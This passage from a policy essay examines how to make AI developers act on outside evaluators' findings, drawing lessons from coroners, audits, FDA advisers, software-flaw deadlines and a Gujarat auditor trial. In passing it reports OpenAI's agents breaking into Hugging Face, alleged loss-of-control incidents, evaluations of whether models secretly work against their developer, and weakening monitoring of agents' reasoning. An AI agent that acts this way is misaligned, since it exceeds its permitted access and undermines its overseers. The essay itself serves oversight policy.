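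The Australian state of Victoria has a stronger version. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had three months to answer a coroner's recommendations, and the court must put their answers online. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed organisations at least six months after they had received recommendations. Of 153 organisations, 90 took part, and they described what they had done about 164 recommendations:

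| What the organisation did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the recommendation | 60 | 37% |
| Had already taken the action for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| Rejected the recommendation | 45 | 27% |

Organisations adopted 57% of the recommendations that asked for something they had not already done. That is probably an upper limit, since organisations were describing their own behaviour and the less cooperative ones may have skipped the survey. They were still deciding what action to take on 9 of the 60 recommendations they had adopted.

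It's unclear how much the duty contributed. A 2008 study found that Victorian organisations had fully or partly accepted 39% of recommendations before replies became compulsory. Sutherland and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, which would suggest no improvement, because the outcome of 34% of the recommendations in the earlier study was unknown. Some organisations did report feeling pressure. For 62% of the adopted recommendations, they called the reputational damage of not acting an important reason, and for 52% they cited the compulsory public reply.

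Some rejections reflected problems with the recommendations themselves. Organisations called 40% of the rejected recommendations impractical and 36% irrelevant to their work. Only 53 of the 90 organisations had been able to give the coroner information during the investigation, and recommendations arrived on average nearly three years after the death. An AI evaluator could avoid making impractical recommendations by discussing drafts with the developer, though the evaluator should keep control of the final wording. Replies needn't cost much, since 79% of the Victorian organisations spent less than $20,000 on theirs.

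Only 5 of those 90 organisations were private companies. A hospital doesn't lose customers to other hospitals by retraining its nurses, so the Victorian figures are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a similar duty when a rival is about to launch.

### Adopting advice or explaining why not

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and respond to its recommendations. If the result is anything short of fully positive, Article 37(6) gives the company one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it doesn't carry one out, it must justify the decision and describe what it has done instead. The company must publish the audit and its response, apart from sensitive material, within three months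 of receiving the audit.

This duty's wording would be the easiest of those here to copy for AI. It covers each recommendation, sets a deadline and lets a regulator compare the auditor's text with the company's. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers has no equivalent. But the first audits came out only in late 2024, and there doesn't yet seem to be a reliable measure of how many recommendations platforms adopt or whether their users are safer. The audits also check a running service against an existing law, whereas an evaluator who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release often has no such law to cite.

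The older "comply or explain" rule requires British listed companies to follow a code of good governance, on matters such as having independent directors, or explain each departure to their shareholders. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, examined 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained very little information.

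In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno also found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the rest, including those that fully complied. This is a good argument for allowing exceptions. It also shows why the quality of the reasons matters, since readers must be able to tell a company with unusual circumstances from one giving a stock explanation.

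Shareholders are supposed to judge those explanations, and they can vote directors out or sell their shares. People at risk from an AI model have neither option.

### Advice that usually prevails

When the FDA faces a difficult decision about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public. FDA regulations leave the decision to the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared these votes with the agency's later decisions. The agency acted in line with 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and refused 67% of those they opposed.

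Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) had found a higher rate of disagreement, 22%, in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in most of these disagreements, whereas the later figures suggest that it is more often lenient. The studies covered different years and decisions, and a drug that the FDA first refused and later approved could count as a disagreement or an agreement depending on when the counting stopped. Both studies show that the agency usually agrees with its advisers, but not how often a vote changed its decision, since the advisers and the agency's scientists look at much the same data.

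The FDA's best-known recent departure from its advisers' view concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted that the main trial wasn't good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it in June 2021 on the separate ground that it reduced deposits in the brain, and three advisers resigned in protest. Because the vote and the agency's reasons were public, doctors and insurers could judge the dispute for themselves. Customers couldn't do the same if an AI evaluator advised against a launch in private.

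However, the FDA doesn't sell the drugs. A developer that ignores its advisers is in the drug company's position, so the committees that monitor clinical trials are a closer comparison. The organisation running a large trial often appoints independent experts to review the results as they come in, but doesn't itself see which treatment is doing better. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, usually under rules that it and the organisation agreed on before the trial started.

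In 1989 the committee monitoring the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government sponsored, recommended stopping part of it. Doctors were widely prescribing two of the drugs being tested to prevent deaths after heart attacks. In the trial, 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, and the sponsor stopped giving them. A committee can also object to what a company tells the public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board told the company and government agencies that the figure might rest on outdated data, and a government institute made the concern public. Within days the company published a figure of 76%.

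Clinical trial sponsors rarely seem to reject a monitoring committee's advice to stop a trial, but there is no good count because most recommendations are confidential. The arrangement also depends on the sponsor knowing less than the committee, whereas an AI developer can nearly always claim to have seen something the evaluator missed. A developer could still copy the practice of agreeing on stopping rules in advance.

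### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell the company privately and set a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits up to another 30 days so users can install the fix. No law requires the company to respond, but once the date passes, its customers and hackers can read about the flaw.

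*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records of past vulnerabilities to estimate how likely a company was to release a repair at any given moment. Once a flaw became public, that likelihood rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws. The study was observational, and some flaws may have become public because a repair was already urgent. Still, it's among the more direct evidence from any of these fields that outside pressure changes what companies do.

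Figures in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) also suggest that the deadline set by Google's Project Zero led companies to fix flaws faster. Companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that the team reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. However, companies may have become faster for other reasons, and Google was assessing its own policy.

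Like AI developers, these companies face competitors and would sometimes prefer to keep a flaw quiet. But publishing the details of an AI flaw could help attackers for much longer. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software completely, while a trick for getting round a chatbot's refusals may still work after a fix if the wording is changed slightly. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Evaluators could do the same with most AI findings.

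### Drug safety reports after release

A clinical trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000, so drug regulators keep collecting evidence after approval. American companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about any report of a serious reaction that isn't on the drug's label. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA looks for unusual patterns, investigates them, and can require a new warning or seek the drug's withdrawal.

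*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed 603 possible dangers that the FDA had listed from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly all of which involved changes to the drug's label. Reports therefore often lead to action once the FDA has judged them worth listing, but the 78% figure doesn't cover reports that the agency never listed.

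Drug-safety reporting systems miss most adverse reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Regulators can also be very slow to act on the reports they receive. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that for drugs regulators eventually withdrew, the median time between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years.

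Six years is longer than most AI models stay on sale. Reports about a pill accumulate because its contents stay the same every year, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. One advantage with AI is that developers could search their own records for a suspected fault in an afternoon. The approach used for drugs would suit AI best if reports recorded the exact version of the model and developers had to help the regulator search their records.

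### Which features seem to matter

These duties share several features, but the evidence for each is uneven:

| Feature | Evidence | How well the studies support it |
|---|---|---|
| A date when the finding becomes public | Software companies repaired flaws faster after publication | Fairly well, for software |
| Public replies | Victorian organisations cited publication as a reason for acting | Somewhat, but only from their own accounts |
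| Naming those who don't reply | Some overdue replies reached English coroners after the list appeared | Weakly, since no study isolated the effect |
| A body that judges the answer | The NTSB keeps recommendations open, and American courts can reject a regulation | Plausible, but untested |
| A named recipient | The transport Secretary must answer personally, while some English bodies blamed others | Plausible, but untested |
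| Advice before the decision | More than a third of Victorian recommendations arrived after the organisation had already acted | Plausible, but untested |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and English coroners can both demand an answer within a few months, but neither can order a change. Unlike the coroners, the NTSB follows up for years, and its recommendations usually succeed. The follow-up might explain that record, but so might the NTSB's greater expertise, its specific recommendations or its reports to Congress. Somebody designing a duty for AI developers would do well to include follow-up, which takes few resources and probably helps, without promising to match the NTSB's 82% success rate.

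Better evidence would need a comparison group. Researchers ran a randomised trial with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but it tested how to choose and pay auditors, not whether companies should have to answer them. A regulator could run a similar trial with AI developers, for example by requiring them to publish their answers to a random half of the less dangerous findings and send the other answers only to the evaluator. After a year, an independent laboratory could check how many faults remained in each group.

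Such a trial should count the faults that developers fix, because their replies are a poor measure of safety. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that operators and officials had practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with their duties. An AI developer could likewise answer every finding on time without fixing much.

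## How commercial incentives affect compliance

An honest and careful developer can answer every finding but fix few of the faults. It may have calculated, correctly, that a fix would cost it more than the fault would, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Money also affects the evidence, since evaluators often rely on developers for access, computing power or fees.

### When ignoring a sound warning pays

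Suppose a laboratory's warning means there is a 24% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, as one positive test did in the earlier example. The flaw would cause $1 billion of harm, and delaying the launch to remove it would cost $100 million. The expected loss from releasing now is $240 million (24% of $1 billion), so society does better if the developer waits. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, through compensation and lost business, its own expected loss is $48 million. It would expect to save $52 million by releasing now, even if it fully accepts the laboratory's findings.

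The developer would prefer the delay only if it expected to bear more than about 42% of the harm ($100 million divided by $240 million). Courts might raise its share to half. A rival might launch during the delay and take $80 million of the developer's profits. Some large customers might refuse to buy the model until the finding was resolved, which would cost the developer $70 million.

| Situation | Expected cost of releasing now | Cost of delaying | What the developer does |
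|---|---|---|---|
| It bears a fifth of the harm | $48 million | $100 million | Releases |
| It bears half of the harm | $120 million | $100 million | Delays |
| It bears a fifth, and a rival launches | $48 million | $180 million | Releases |
| It bears half, and a rival launches | $120 million | $180 million | Releases |
| It bears a fifth, and customers refuse | $118 million | $100 million | Delays |
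| It bears half, a rival launches and customers refuse | $190 million | $180 million | Delays |

With these figures, stricter liability is enough to make the developer delay unless a rival is close behind. Delaying would then lose the developer $80 million, but most of this is not a loss to society because the rival gains it. Competition therefore makes a delay more expensive for the developer than for society.

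A rival can also change whether a delay is best for society. If the rival's model has the same flaw and would cause 60% of the harm anyway, the delay prevents only $96 million of expected harm, slightly less than it costs. This is the most persuasive version of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. But it depends on the rival's model being as dangerous, and a developer eager to launch isn't the best judge of that. An evaluator could check by testing both models.

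The developer might also have the cheaper option of withholding only the affected feature. Suppose this costs $30 million and removes four-fifths of the expected harm. The developer's total expected cost would then be about $40 million, less than the $48 million it expects to lose by releasing everything, so it would restrict the feature without being forced to. This may help explain why the public record includes added safeguards and improved tests, but no known case of a developer delaying a launch because of an outside warning.

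All this assumes that the developer accepts the tester's estimate of a 24% chance of a flaw. If the chance were below 10%, releasing would be the right choice even for society, because the expected harm would be less than $100 million. So a manager under pressure to launch only has to persuade herself that the tester's method was crude and the true figure is nearer 8%. She can then release without deciding that other people's losses don't matter.

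OpenAI and Anthropic would object that they aren't ordinary companies. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, its directors had to accept a duty to consider only its mission of benefiting humanity in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Directors who took that literally would count the whole $240 million. But if they believed that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, the mission would give them a reason to launch. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that some current and former OpenAI employees wrote in a 2024 open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special governance structures wouldn't be enough to change this.

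### Who pays evaluators and who picks them

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators' work is rushed because the AI companies "have all the bargaining power". The companies choose the evaluator and the subject of the evaluation, and they sometimes pay for it.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic funds the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

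Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced in December a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some business uses, its report could cost Accenture, its parent company, sales. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this conflict. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it would have much the same conflict if the two developers swapped evaluators.

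Accenture does have the advantage of many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small nonprofit that studies only the most advanced models might have little left to do if two or three developers stopped inviting it. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding evaluators aren't settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

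Refusing fees removes only some of an evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that early access to models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against every personal tie would therefore exclude many qualified people.

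OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 gave each assessor a different task and different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | It will publish two reports, and OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
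| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | It takes no fee, and OpenAI approves its staff |

Transluce explains that OpenAI pays for computing and can screen the proposed staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check outsiders before letting them work near its most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a harsh critic, so requiring it to give a written reason for each rejection would help.

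Goodfire's arrangement looks the least like an independent assessment, because its main audience is the company it works with. thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to please that company, although turning down $5 billion is fairly good evidence of independence.

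What a developer lets evaluators examine may matter more than which evaluators it chooses. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI published a list in September of what it wanted assessors to examine. The list included whether its teams had followed the conditions in a safety case (a structured argument that an activity is safe enough). According to thezvi, none of the four November projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's project was "less expansive" than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. An evaluator can report honestly on a narrow question while nobody examines the one that would embarrass the developer. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still add a check on its own compliance.

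### Who controls what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

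Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic both pays its first embedded evaluator and can approve what that evaluator publishes. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

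METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

The November terms are better in this respect. Transluce controls its report, can state publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. It will send the complete version to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in one of those models, it could tell the Committee but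 not the public.

Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because casual remarks are often wrong. But OpenAI may be the only source of confirmation, and it has an interest in the answer.

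Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there are no established standards for embedded evaluations yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

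OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix a fault before the evaluator publishes it. That time should have a fixed limit, as with software flaws, or a developer could keep the fault private until after a launch.

### Who can end the work

A developer can influence an evaluator's report without threatening the evaluator. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report. Evaluators have little reason to invent such an admission, so it is some of the best available evidence that dependence on access affects what the public reads.

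One measure discussed in October would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

Employees are exposed to commercial pressure too. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published their objections. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

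Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said managers told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next".

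OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which asked it to keep working with outside evaluators.

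It is unclear from these statements who is right, because OpenAI named the kind of rule it thought the researchers had broken but didn't say what they had done. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a policy so broad that anyone who worked closely with METR would eventually have broken it. Either way, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they don't know which conversations are safe. A written list of what staff may share would reduce that fear without requiring OpenAI to reopen the dismissals.

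Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI hasn't done so. In November it named METR as one of its assessors, though with a narrower task than METR had wanted.

### A trial of better incentives for auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to have yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules and randomly put the rest under new ones:

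- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

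The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This may be because the regulator tended to punish only extreme violations, so an honest report was most likely to lead to punishment for those plants.

Since the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It also doesn't show that AI evaluators are as corrupt as Gujarat's auditors were, and the published record gives no reason to think so. METR and Apollo have both published findings that embarrassed developers. The lesson that applies best to AI evaluation is that the same people report differently when someone else chooses and pays them.

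Most AI evaluation lacks two features of Gujarat's audit system. The law required plants to accept an audit, so an honest auditor couldn't lose access to the whole industry. The regulator could also punish a plant for what the auditor found. If honest reports had gone only to plant managers, pollution might not have fallen at all.

### What pushes developers to comply

Businesses that buy AI have real influence over developers, at least when the businesses themselves bear the risk. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop training its models on data that customers sent through its API unless they agreed. That May, Samsung banned its staff from using chatbots after some uploaded confidential code to ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on its customers' conversations. This sequence doesn't prove that buyers caused the changes,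 but confidentiality was clearly a condition of selling to them.

Buyers have less reason to pay for safety that protects other people. A bank will ask whether a chatbot leaks customer data, but if the same model could help someone grow a virus, the bank would suffer no more than anyone else. In the worked example, customers could pressure the developer to delay only because they cared enough about the flaw to withhold $70 million.

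Insurers could influence developers by asking about unresolved findings before setting a price. But an insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the law makes the developer responsible for a fifth of the harm, the premium will reflect only that fifth. Insurance can even weaken the incentive to delay release. If the developer bought a fixed-price policy before the laboratory's report arrived, the insurer will pay most of the $48 million, and the developer has almost nothing to lose by releasing.

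There is little sign so far that insurers are improving developers' behaviour. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion makes the customer bear its own losses, which encourages care, but it also means no insurer inspects the customer's safeguards.

Reputation seems to affect what companies promise more than what they do. Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise of embedded assessors the day Amodei made it, while the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news. Two months later, Transluce said its access to OpenAI was "not comparable" to an employee's.

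An older set of promises shows a similar gap. In 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report flaws, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

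Like the scores for safety frameworks, these scores are a poor measure of safety, but they show how far the public could check the promises. The highest-scoring company's agents later broke into Hugging Face, so even a company that mostly keeps its promises can have serious accidents if the promises don't cover the right things.

Regulation can change this calculation. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million. If the law required the delay in the worked example, a 6% chance of that fine would offset the $52 million the developer saves by not delaying. But under the EU's Code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, so it could be fined mainly for skipping a test or misleading the regulator.

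The evidence that rules have changed behaviour is mixed. The Commission could already fine developers when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, yet SecureBio's test of the model was still rushed. However, OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord carries no penalty, so political pressure may have some effect even without a fine. California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI had been negotiating with evaluators since at least early October, so the lawsuit probably didn't prompt the agreements, although fear of one might have.

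### Comparing the remedies

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of that report is $600,000 in annual revenue. Each remedy either reduces that cost or raises the cost of a lenient report.

With pooled funding, developers pay a levy into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so a developer can no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But AI evaluators also need computing power and access to the models, so even METR, which takes no fees, has a reason to be cordial to developers. The fund would therefore have to cover computing power too, and a law or contract would have to guarantee access. The fund's managers would also need protection from pressure by developers, who would want a say in how the money was spent.

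Random assignment stops developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. It is harder to arrange for AI than for factory audits because evaluators are scarce and specialised. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of viruses can't replace one that analyses its inner workings. Even with only three qualified candidates, a random draw would prevent the developer from always picking its favourite. The developer could keep the right to object on security grounds, if an independent party judged the objection.

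Back-checks make it risky for an evaluator to be lenient. If exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million in future work, an honest report is more profitable once a lenient one has more than a 6% chance of being exposed. Checking one report in ten would be enough if the checks caught more than 60% of the lenient ones. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model so that another team could repeat the tests. Repeating tests would work well for counts, such as how often a filter failed, but two honest experts might still disagree about whether a safety case was convincing, and a regulator that punished every disagreement would encourage evaluators to copy each other.

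The fourth remedy is to ban evaluators from having other business with the developers they evaluate. In September, a group of evaluators asked for this in an open letter that also called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter. The ban would rule out Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic and would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be impartial.

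American law made a similar change for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The effect of this change is uncertain. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between fees for non-audit work and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Audit fees alone may be a strong reason to keep a client happy, in which case restricting other work leaves the larger incentive in place.

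For AI, a ban would also exclude some of the few firms big enough to supply a large team at short notice. A ban would therefore work better alongside pooled funding, which could pay smaller evaluators to grow. With random assignment and pooled funding, a regulator would need fewer back-checks, because an evaluator that couldn't lose its next job over a harsh report would have little to gain from a lenient one.
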